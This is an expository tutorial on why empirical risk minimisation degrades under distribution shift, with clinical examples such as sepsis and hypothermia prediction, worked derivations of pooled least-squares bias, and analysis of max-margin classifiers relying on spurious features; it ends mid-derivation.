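# Empirical risk minimisation under distribution shift: why it becomes unstable, and when stable prediction methods do better

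## What does empirical risk minimisation promise, and what counts as a distribution shift?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to fit a prediction model, chooses the candidate model with the lowest average error on the training data. Ordinary regression does this, as do tree ensembles and neural networks, with or without a penalty on complicated models. ERM works well when new cases resemble the old ones. A distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome between the training data and the setting where people use the model. Under a shift, an ERM model may lose a little accuracy or nearly all of it. Researchers have therefore proposed stable prediction methods, which aim to keep error low and consistent across environments not yet sampled.

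Sepsis prediction is a recent example. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. They used one Swiss dataset, HiRID, and two from the United States, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A convolutional network trained on the Swiss data scored 0.748 on Swiss test patients, 0.665 on MIMIC-IV and 0.610 on eICU.

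Those falls could mean that the American patients are harder to predict for any model, or that the Swiss model is the wrong one for them. Networks of the same design trained on local data help to separate these causes. They scored 0.750 on MIMIC-IV and 0.702 on eICU. Sepsis is therefore about as predictable in MIMIC-IV as in HiRID, and the whole loss on MIMIC-IV comes from the mismatch between model and patients. On eICU, roughly a third of the fall (0.046 of 0.138) reflects a harder dataset, and the rest comes from the mismatch.

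Clinical researchers call this a failure of transportability, which *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* defines as a model's ability to maintain its performance in a population separate from the one its data came from. The Swiss network is a bad case, but not a very unusual one. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, found that the AUROC of published intensive-care models dropped by 0.037 on average in external data, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies.

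Surgical models show a similar gap. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a systematic review of 28 studies of models that predict dangerous cooling during an operation. The pooled C-index (the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.84 on the training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. The internal and external pools cover different sets of models, so the difference of 0.08 is not the loss of any one model. Yesil attributes the difference to local overfitting, but ordinary overfitting would already have opened a gap between training patients and other patients at the same hospital. The problem seems to arise when models are used at a different hospital, which the theory behind ERM does not cover.

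### Risk, empirical risk and the guarantee

A loss $\ell(f(x),y)\ge 0$ measures how far a model's prediction $f(x)$ lies from the outcome $y$. Squared error is one choice; another is a loss of 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss under the distribution $P$ that generates the cases:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over $n$ training cases, and ERM picks the model $\hat f$ that makes it smallest within a chosen set $\mathcal F$:

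$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat R(f).$$

Often the data come from several sources, such as hospitals. Pooled ERM merges them first. If source $e$ contributes $n_e$ of the $n$ cases and has empirical risk $\hat R^e(f)$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\hat R_{\text{pool}}(f)=\sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R^e(f),$$

so a hospital with nine-tenths of the patients carries nine-tenths of the weight. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, writes the principle as an unweighted sum of the risks in the training environments, which leads to the same choice when the sources are equally large.

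Why should a low average on old cases mean a low average on new ones? For a single model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers is enough. ERM, however, chooses its model after looking at the data, and the winner among many candidates owes part of its score to luck. The argument therefore needs all the candidates' empirical risks to be close to their true risks at the same time. Suppose every one of them is within $\varepsilon$, and let $f^*$ be the candidate with the lowest true risk. Then

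$$R_P(\hat f)\;\le\;\hat R(\hat f)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat R(f^*)+\varepsilon\;\le\;R_P(f^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest empirical risk. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are $M$ candidates, then $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/2n}$ suffices with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidates, 10,000 training cases and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03, so the chosen model's risk is within about 0.06 of the best candidate's. The bound holds whatever the shape of $P$, which is a large part of ERM's appeal, but it requires the training cases to be independent draws from $P$ and the new cases to come from $P$ too.

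With few cases, $\varepsilon$ is large, and accuracy can fall without any shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for preoperative prediction*, fitted gradient-boosted trees to 322 surgical patients at a hospital in Chengdu, again to predict cooling. Because of overfitting, AUROC fell from 0.933 on those patients to 0.821 on 138 others set aside at random from the same hospital. At a second hospital in the city, AUROC was 0.870. The confidence intervals for 0.821 and 0.870 overlap widely, so the change of hospital did no visible harm. Data from an outside hospital do not always differ in ways that matter.

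Now suppose that people use the model where cases follow another distribution, $Q$. Its risk there is

$$R_Q(\hat f)=R_P(\hat f)+\big[R_Q(\hat f)-R_P(\hat f)\big].$$

More data from $P$ brings the first term down towards the best the candidates can achieve under $P$. The argument does not bound the bracketed term, which may be zero, negative or very large, and we cannot tell which from a held-out test set drawn from $P$.

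ERM's guarantee can extend to new environments if the training hospitals and the future hospitals are all random draws from one population of hospitals. Arjovsky points out that ERM is then an optimal principle for minimising average error over that population, so long as one assumes nothing else about it. He finds this assumption too strong because future environments are seldom random draws from the same pool as the training ones, and too weak because we usually know something about how environments differ, which ERM leaves unused. The sample size in this argument is the number of hospitals, so three hospitals with 70,000 patients each are still only three draws. Arjovsky nevertheless concludes that ERM is essentially the best choice for someone who cares about average error, can defend the random-draw assumption and knows nothing else about the environments.

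### Environments and the kinds of shift

An environment is a source of data, such as a hospital, a state or a year, with its own joint distribution $P^e(x,y)$. A joint distribution can be factored as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital may admit older patients, but a patient with given measurements runs the same risk as before. In a label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, as when sepsis becomes twice as common on a ward but the measurements of septic patients follow the same distribution as before. In a conditional shift, which many authors call concept drift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside warning system developed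 on data from Boston, gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier, so that the same physiological state leads to deterioration less often.

The same paper's example of covariate shift is a cardiac centre whose patients have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, so predicted risk rises without a matching rise in actual events. But under a pure covariate shift, an accurate model would still predict these patients' risk correctly, and events would rise with the predictions. If they do not, either $P(y\mid x)$ has also changed or the model's estimate of it was wrong from the start.

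Label shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$, but by Bayes' rule it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If the overall rate rises from 4% to 8%, the factor is about 2.1, and a patient whose risk was 20% now has a risk of 34%. The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but the predicted probabilities are all too low. Knowing the new rate is enough to correct them. Other conditional shifts are rarely so easy to correct.

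Real moves between hospitals combine all of these shifts. Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output, between pairs of their datasets. Depending on the pair, 18 to 29 of them differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. But with over 200,000 stays, even trivial differences reach significance. The two American datasets had the largest number of significant differences (29), but only seven measurements had a medium or large effect size, compared with 16 and 18 for the Swiss-American pairs. Both comparisons cover only the inputs, so they show that $P(x)$ changed but not whether $P(y\mid x)$ did.

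### Stable and unstable features

A stable feature is an input whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment under consideration. An unstable feature has a relation to the outcome that changes between environments, and the literature calls this association a spurious correlation. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a hospital warning system that uses how often staff order laboratory tests and check on a patient. These habits can track deterioration closely in one hospital, because worried clinicians order more tests, but they differ in the next hospital even though the physiology is the same.

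Arjovsky gives a small model in which an input $X_1$ is standard normal, the outcome is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, and a second input is $X_2=\beta Y+\text{noise}$, with both noises standard normal. Only $\beta$ differs between environments. The relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is stable, so the prediction $f=X_1$ has an expected squared error of 1 in every environment. The prediction $f=X_2/10$ has an error of 0.01 where $\beta=10$, a hundredth of the error from using $X_1$, but its error is 2.01 where $\beta=20$ and about 882 where $\beta=-200$. A pooled fit to environments with $\beta=10$ and $\beta=20$ relies heavily on $X_2$ because this lowers the average training loss.

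Stability is relative to a set of environments. If $\beta$ were 10 in every hospital, $X_2$ would be a stable feature and ignoring it would needlessly reduce accuracy.

### Measuring error over several environments

Suppose a model $f$ has risk $R^e(f)$ in each of $m$ test environments. Average error is the mean of these risks, stability error is their standard deviation, and worst-environment risk is the largest of them:

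$$\mathrm{AE}(f)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(f),$$

$$\mathrm{SE}(f)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(R^e(f)-\mathrm{AE}(f)\big)^2},$$

$$\mathrm{WR}(f)=\max_{e}R^e(f).$$

"Stability" in this sense is unrelated to algorithmic stability, which means that changing one training example has little effect on the fitted model.

The measures can disagree about which of two models is better. Here are invented error rates in three hospitals:

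| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average error | Stability error | Worst-environment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Model A does better on average and in two of the three hospitals, while Model B does better on the other two measures. Choosing between them requires a non-statistical judgement about whether it is acceptable to give Hospital 3 worse predictions than Model B would.

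In practice, averages hide such differences between settings. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, lists a 2026 model by Tang and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.720 in internal validation and of 0.577 and 0.798 in two external cohorts. The external mean of 0.69 suggests a mild decline, but in one cohort the model did little better than guessing. Performance can also vary between sites when a model is good overall. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool used at hundreds of American hospitals.

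Each measure has a weakness. A model with an error of 0.40 in every hospital has a stability error of zero but is worse than both A and B everywhere, so stability error means little without the average error. An average over environments depends on how likely each environment is, which people can seldom state. Worst-environment risk doesn't require these probabilities, and Arjovsky uses it, taking the maximum over all environments that the model might face. He concedes that an environment can then determine the comparison simply because it is noisier than the rest. eICU may be such an environment, since even locally trained networks did worse there. The maximum over three test hospitals is also only a lower bound on the maximum over every hospital that might buy the model.

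### What one knows about the target

How much can be done about a shift depends on what data are available from the target, the environment where the model will be used. Without target data, a method can rely only on data from the training environments and on assumptions about how the target may differ from them. Researchers mainly design stable prediction methods for this setting.

Unlabelled target data are inputs without outcomes, such as a new hospital's blood pressures and laboratory results before anyone has established who had sepsis. A modeller can use them to detect a change in $P(x)$ and reweight the training cases to match the new distribution. Detecting a change in $P(y\mid x)$ requires more information, because two hospitals with identical inputs and opposite outcomes would supply identical unlabelled data.

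Labelled target examples do give information about $P(y\mid x)$, and a local model may need surprisingly few of them to beat an imported one. When Tranchellini and colleagues trained a convolutional network from scratch on 5% of the MIMIC-IV training data, it scored 0.523, far below the 0.665 of the imported Swiss network. With 10% it scored 0.686. On eICU the local network was already slightly ahead at 5%, with 0.624 against 0.610. Retraining the imported network on local records was the most reliable choice when those records made up a tenth or less of the local training data. However, the study counts anything up to 8,000 stays as a small amount of target data, and a rural hospital might need years to collect that many.

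## How does a pooled fit come to rely on relations that do not hold elsewhere?

An unstable input can gain weight in a pooled fit by lowering the average training loss. This can happen because the input is an effect of the outcome, because it substitutes for part of a relation that the model cannot express, or because the people who collected the data chose cases in a way that associated it with the outcome.

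### An effect of the outcome among the inputs

In Arjovsky's two-input model, only the multiplier $\beta$ differed between environments. Now keep $\beta$ at 1 and let the noise in $X_2$ vary instead:

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X_2=Y+u,$$

where $X_1$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1, $u$ has variance $c$, and all three are independent with mean 0. If $Y$ is the severity of an illness and $X_2$ the number of laboratory tests that doctors order, $c$ is small in a hospital where a strict protocol ties tests to severity.

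*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced this example with a different scaling. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) uses the form given here.

A linear rule predicts $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$. After substituting the definitions of $Y$ and $X_2$, the prediction error is

$$Y-w_1X_1-w_2X_2=(1-w_1-w_2)X_1+(1-w_2)\varepsilon-w_2u.$$

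The three terms are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+(1-w_2)^2+c\,w_2^2.$$

Only the first term contains $w_1$, and choosing $w_1=1-w_2$ makes it zero. Setting the derivative of the other two terms to zero gives $1-w_2=c\,w_2$, and therefore

$$w_1=\frac{c}{1+c},\qquad w_2=\frac{1}{1+c},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

When $c$ is small, $X_2$ is nearly a copy of the outcome and takes nearly all the weight.

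If we pool two equally large environments, with $c=0.1$ and $c=0.4$, the average expected error is the same expression with $c$ replaced by its mean, 0.25, because the error is linear in $c$. The weights are then $0.25/1.25=0.2$ on $X_1$ and $1/1.25=0.8$ on $X_2$, and the training error is $0.2^2+0.25\times0.8^2=0.2$. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) treats several environments by averaging their weights, which would put 0.81 on $X_2$. Pooled least squares instead averages the noise variances, although the difference is small here.

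With these weights fixed, the error in a new environment is $0.04+0.64c$. Where $c=4$, this comes to 2.6. Suppose next that the relation changes sign, so that $X_2=-Y+u$ with $u$ of variance 0.25. The prediction error becomes

$$Y-0.2X_1-0.8(-Y+u)=1.6X_1+1.8\varepsilon-0.8u,$$

and its expected square is $2.56+3.24+0.16=5.96$. A rule that uses $X_1$ alone still has an expected squared error of 1 everywhere.

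| Environment | Pooled fit | $X_1$ alone | Best linear rule for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.1$ (training) | 0.104 | 1 | 0.091 |
| $c=0.4$ (training) | 0.296 | 1 | 0.286 |
| $c=4$ | 2.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $X_2=-Y+u$, variance of $u$ 0.25 | 5.96 | 1 | 0.2 |

The pooled fit is an excellent model of its training environments. It comes within about 0.013 of the best linear rule for each, and fresh patients from the same two hospitals would confirm its error of 0.2. Nobody who saw only those patients would prefer $X_1$ alone, with five times the error. Yet the outcome has a variance of 2, so in the last two environments the pooled fit does worse than predicting the same average value for everyone. (The pooled fit and $X_1$ alone break even at $c=1.5$.)

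In this example, the way $Y$ arises from $X_1$ never changes, but the distribution of $Y$ given both inputs does. If the noises are normal, the mean of this distribution is $(cX_1+X_2)/(1+c)$, which depends on $c$. Adding $X_2$ to the inputs therefore creates a conditional shift that is absent when $X_1$ is the only input.

More data would not help. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, give a formula for the bias in a single environment, and it extends directly to pooled data. Write the outcome as $Y=X^\top\beta^*+\varepsilon$, where $\beta^*$ is nonzero only for the stable inputs. With $m$ equally large environments, pooled least squares converges to

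$$\beta^*+\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^eX^e],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average over environments of $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$. In the worked example, $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $X_1$ and has a covariance of 1 with $X_2$, and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

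The stable weights $(1,0)$ therefore become $(0.2,0.8)$. The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more patients from the same two hospitals only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

A simulation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* is consistent with this account. It used five-dimensional versions of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$, and five training environments of 1,000 cases each. Over 500 repetitions, ERM's squared error in the coefficients averaged 0.582 for the stable inputs and 0.581 for the unstable ones. These errors are nearly equal, as in the small example, where $X_1$ loses exactly as much weight as $X_2$ gains.

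The bias disappears only if the environments' contributions cancel. If one hospital had $X_2=Y+u$ and an equally large one had $X_2=-Y+u$, the average covariance of $\varepsilon$ with $X_2$ would be zero, and the pooled fit would use $X_1$ alone. Such cancellation is unlikely, and if the first hospital had three times as many patients, with $u$ of variance 0.25 in both, the pooled fit would already give $X_2$ a weight of 0.25.

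Choosing variables on the pooled data does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, analysed a standard Bayesian method that computes the probability of each subset of inputs. They proved that, unless the unstable associations cancel, the probability of the true stable subset becomes negligible relative to that of the full set as the pooled data grow. In their simulations, two of ten inputs were stable. Raising the sample from 50 to 200 cases per environment did little to help this method or a pooled lasso find exactly those two, whereas methods that compared environments improved substantially. These results measure recovery of the right variables rather than predictive accuracy. A model can include an unstable input with too small a weight to matter, although in the worked example the weight is 0.8.

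Merging the data also hides evidence that a relation is unstable. Separate fits to the two training hospitals would give $X_2$ coefficients of 0.91 and 0.71, and in large samples a gap of that size reveals the instability. A pooled fit gives only an average of the two. Reweighting whole hospitals cannot bring the coefficient near zero, because the result always lies between those two values. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly criticise the common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets. The makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that both sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This makes the two sets more alike but discards information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

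### A relation that the model cannot express

An input can also receive weight without being an effect of the outcome, and without any conditional shift. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, studied outcomes of the form

$$Y=S^\top\beta_S+g(S)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ contains the stable features, $g(S)$ is a nonlinear part such as an interaction, and $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of all inputs. The unstable features $V$ have true coefficients of zero. The analyst doesn't know which features are stable and fits a linear model in $S$ and $V$, leaving out $g(S)$. We assume all variables, including $g(S)$, have mean zero.

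Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with every input. For $V$ this means

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V\,(Y-S^\top b_S-V^\top b_V)\big]=0,$$

where $b_S$ and $b_V$ are the fitted coefficients in a very large sample. Substituting the true form of $Y$ and solving for $b_V$ gives

$$b_V=\mathbb{E}[VV^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[V g(S)]+\mathbb{E}[VV^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[VS^\top]\,(\beta_S-b_S).$$

The first term is the direct effect of the omission. The fit gives $V$ weight because $V$ correlates with what the model left out. The second term arises because the omission usually distorts $b_S$ as well, and $V$ then partly offsets this distortion through its correlation with $S$.

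One can eliminate $b_S$ by first regressing $V$ on $S$ and keeping the residual $\tilde V$, the part of $V$ that no linear function of $S$ explains. Then

$$b_V=\mathbb{E}[\tilde V\tilde V^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde V g(S)].$$

The last formula gives zero bias whenever $\tilde V$ is uncorrelated with $g(S)$, so a correlation between $V$ and $S$ does not bias the estimate if the model omits nothing. Kuang and colleagues' claim that a correlation of $V$ with either $g(S)$ or $S$ biases the estimate is therefore slightly too strong.

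A small case makes the size of the problem visible. Let $S$ be a single standard normal feature and let $Y=S+(S^2-1)+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ of variance 1. In the training environment, let $V=(S^2-1)+u$, with $u$ of variance 1. The omitted term $S^2-1$ has variance 2 and is uncorrelated with $S$, so $\tilde V=V$ and

$$b_V=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,\,S^2-1)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

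The training error is 1.67, compared with 3 for a linear model without $V$. At another hospital, where $V=-(S^2-1)+u$, the same model's error is 7. A model with an $S^2$ term would have put no weight on $V$ and had an error of 1 at both hospitals. $P(Y\mid S,V)$ is the same at both, so this is a pure covariate shift. The error rises because the shift is combined with a misspecified model.

A penalty on large coefficients does not single out such inputs, although analysts often hope it will deal with them. The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and can set some of them exactly to zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares and shrinks them all. Neither penalty depends on why an input predicts well. In the case just given, after both inputs are scaled to unit variance, the covariance with the outcome is 1 for $S$ and 1.15 for $V$. Since the two inputs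 are uncorrelated, ridge shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion, and the lasso drops $S$ first as the penalty rises. Cross-validation on the training environment does not help to choose a better penalty, because $V$ also reduces the error on held-out cases from that environment.

Kuang and colleagues found the same thing in simulations with ten inputs, five of them unstable. With 2,000 training cases, the coefficients on the unstable inputs, which should all have been zero, had absolute values summing to 0.332 under ordinary least squares, 0.334 under the lasso and 0.335 under ridge. They describe the penalised methods as performing even worse than least squares, but the gap is tiny. The important point is that the penalties brought no improvement. More data brought none either: the least-squares figure was 0.331 with 1,000 cases and 0.338 with 4,000. (Their own remedy, which reweights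 the cases to make the inputs uncorrelated, brought it down to 0.077 with 2,000 cases.)

Fan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about inputs that are effects of the outcome. The pooled squared loss curves upwards around the biased solution, so a penalised fit is still pulled towards that solution rather than towards $\beta^*$.

### Biased selection of the sample

In the examples so far, the unstable association exists among the patients themselves, but it can also arise entirely from the choice of cases. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on it learns to classify green images as cows and beige images as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

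Suppose, to make the mechanism explicit, that cows and camels are equally common and that each kind stands on grass half the time and on sand half the time. The background then carries no information about the animal. Now suppose that a website keeps every picture of a cow on grass or a camel on sand, but only a quarter of the others. Among its pictures of cows, the share on grass is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.25\times0.5}=0.8.$$

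If the website keeps only a ninth of the others, the share is 0.9. Arjovsky and colleagues use these two proportions for their two training environments. A pooled fit that uses only the background will classify about 85% of the pictures correctly, although the association exists only on the websites. Selection here depends on both the outcome (the animal) and an input (the background), so it changes $P(Y\mid X)$. Even a model flexible enough to fit any relation between background and animal would therefore learn the wrong one.

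Selection that depends only on the inputs is less dangerous. Kuang and colleagues used it to create their environments. In one setting, they drew $V$ independently of $S$ and kept each case with probability $|r|^{-5D}$, where $D$ is the distance between one unstable feature and $f(S)=S^\top\beta_S+g(S)$, the part of the outcome that the stable features determine. For negative $r$, they measured the distance from $f(S)$ to the negative of that feature, which makes the association negative. With $r=1.7$, a case has a 77% chance of staying in the sample at distance 0.1 and a 7% chance at distance 1. The cases they kept show a strong association between $V$ and $Y$ that was absent before selection.

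This selection rule does not depend on the noise in $Y$, so the distribution of $Y$ given $S$ and $V$ is the same before and after selection. In a large sample, a model with the right nonlinear terms would give $V$ a weight near zero. The linear models failed because they lacked those terms and $V$ acted as a proxy for them. As selection grew stronger, with $r$ rising from 1.5 to 2.0, the summed error in the least-squares coefficients on the unstable features rose from 0.243 to 0.441.

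In real data, it matters a great deal whether the outcome affected who entered the sample. A hospital that admits older patients selects on an input, age. A registry that records mild cases only when a certain test was positive selects jointly on the outcome and an input, so its data will show an association between the test and severity that another registry's data may lack.

### When pooled fitting is safe

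Pooled ERM is safe in large samples if the data include all the stable features, the model can express the true relation, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in the training and target environments, and the target inputs lie within the range of the training inputs. Under these conditions, the best prediction from all the inputs is the stable rule $f^*(S)$. Adding an unstable feature to that rule cannot lower the expected loss, and the feature's weight tends to zero as the data grow.

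Each condition is necessary for this argument. If a stable feature is missing from the data, an unstable one can stand in for it, as $V$ did for $g(S)$. The worked example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ has no missing feature and no misspecification within either training environment, but the argument fails there because $P(Y\mid X)$ changes between environments. Similarly, Zheng and Teng state that ERM's solution is itself an invariant predictor if the linear causal relation between inputs and outcome is the same everywhere and hidden variables do not disturb it. One has to read their assumption as excluding inputs like $X_2$, since their own formula gives such an input a positive weight.

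In the safe case, other methods can also improve little on ERM. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability of the outcome as its loss, and with normal noise it is ordinary least squares. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that under covariate shift, with a correctly specified parametric model and a large enough sample, no method trained on the same data has a better worst-case guarantee than maximum likelihood, up to a constant factor. Weighting the training cases to resemble the target is less efficient here, because it discards information about coefficients that are the same in the training and target data.

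Their linear example shows what the shift does cost. Let the $d$ training inputs be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target inputs have mean vector $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ cases and noise of variance 1, the expected squared error beyond the noise is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\alpha\rVert^2+\sigma^2d}{n}.$$

For 10 inputs, 1,000 cases and no shift, the estimation error is 0.01. If the mean moves by a distance of 10, the error is eleven times as large, at 0.11. It still goes to zero as $n$ grows, unlike the bias in the earlier examples.

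This linear model can extrapolate beyond its training inputs because a few coefficients fix the whole relation. Flexible models cannot count on that, since two functions may agree on every training input and differ elsewhere. For them, the usual argument assumes that no input is more than $C$ times as common in the target as in training. With $p$ and $q$ as the densities of the inputs in the two environments,

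$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-f^*)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\tfrac{q(X)}{p(X)}(f-f^*)^2\Big]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_P[(f-f^*)^2].$$

If the error relative to $f^*$ vanishes in training, it vanishes in the target too. But the effective sample is smaller. With $C=25$, 10,000 cases are equivalent to about 400.

Even if large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, as Ge and colleagues argue, the remaining error may still matter. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that ERM can multiply a small approximation error by nearly the full factor $C$, even with unlimited data. Their construction needs only two candidate models. Suppose one is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 in any environment. The other is exactly right on 96% of the training inputs and wrong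 by just under 0.5 on the remaining 4%, so its average squared error in training is slightly below 0.01. ERM therefore chooses the second model. If every target case comes from that 4%, which corresponds to $C=25$, the chosen model's squared error on the target is almost 0.25.

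## Why do neural networks use unstable features even when a stable rule fits the training data?

In the worked examples so far, the unstable input gave the model information that the stable input lacked or that the model could not extract from it. In many classification tasks, the stable input is sufficient. In the pictures of cows and camels, for example, the animal's shape is enough to label every training case correctly, yet networks often rely on the background anyway. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the reason in tasks they deliberately made easy.

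In these tasks, the stable features determine the label exactly, can separate the classes with a linear rule, and have the same distribution in every environment. The unstable feature takes two values, $+B$ and $-B$, like a background that is either green or yellow. It is independent of the stable features given the label, and is a separate input to the model. Labels are coded as $+1$ and $-1$. The unstable feature's sign matches the label in most training cases, which form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. Environments differ only in the unstable feature, for example in how often its sign matches the label.

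### Geometric skew

When a linear classifier can fit every training case, many different weights will do. Gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches one particular choice, the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training case. This is the classifier with the smallest weights (in squared norm) that satisfies

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1\quad\text{for every training case } i.$$

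Suppose there is one stable feature, equal to the label, and $B=1$. The data then lie at only four points, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the maximum-margin classifier gives the unstable feature a weight of zero, even if that feature matches the label in 99% of cases, because the number of cases at a point does not affect the margin. A correlation between the unstable feature and the label in the training data is therefore not enough to make the classifier use that feature.

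Real cases, however, vary in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the maximum-margin classifier for handwritten digits needs larger weights as the training set grows. They suspect, but have not proved, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. The majority is larger than the minority, so it would contain more of these cases.

An invented example shows the consequence. Let the stable feature equal $y$ in 99% of cases and only $0.2y$ in the remaining, hard cases. Among 1,000 majority cases, about ten are hard, while ten minority cases have a 90% chance of including none. If they include none, the weights $w_s$ on the stable feature and $w_u$ on the unstable one have to satisfy

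$$0.2\,w_s+w_u\ge1,\qquad w_s-w_u\ge1.$$

The first condition comes from the hard majority cases and the second from the minority. With $w_u=0$, the smallest solution is $w_s=5$, which has a squared norm of 25. The smallest solution overall is $w_s=5/3$ and $w_u=2/3$, which has a squared norm of 3.2. If a hard case later appears with the opposite background, its score is $1/3-2/3=-1/3$, and this classifier gets it wrong. The rule that uses the stable feature alone makes no errors in any environment.

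Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the norm needed to fit all training cases with the stable features alone, and $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ the norm needed to fit only the minority. For $B=1$, their theorem says roughly that

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}}\;\le\;w_u\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1.$$

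In the example, the two norms are 1 and 5, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. These are not very informative, but the bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the minority shrinks, the lower bound approaches 1, and reversing the sign of the unstable feature then subtracts 2 from a margin of 1. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, the upper bound is zero.

They also tested the idea on a dataset of people's habits and obesity levels, in which public transport use is almost unrelated to obesity. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the original training data classified every test case correctly. They then drew a biased training sample, with 581 people for whom public transport use matched the label and ten for whom it did not. After retraining on this sample, the classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where public transport use matched the label and 57.2% of those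 where it did not.

For neural networks, the geometric argument is only an analogy, but it helped explain a strange result with pictures of cats and dogs. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted nearly all the training pictures blue and about 20 of them green, regardless of the animal. A ResNet, a standard image network, was less accurate on green test pictures by at least 20 percentage points, even though colour had no correlation with the label. Their explanation is that the blue channel minus the green channel contains a copy of the picture, with its sign reversed in green pictures. A classifier that uses this difference works on almost every training picture but fails on green ones. The drop in accuracy was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green.

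### Statistical skew

In the four-point dataset, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the unstable feature, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. Let $p$ be the majority's share of the data. With an exponential loss, weights that start at zero and infinitely small steps, the weights after training time $t$ satisfy

$$w_s+w_u=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_s-w_u=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

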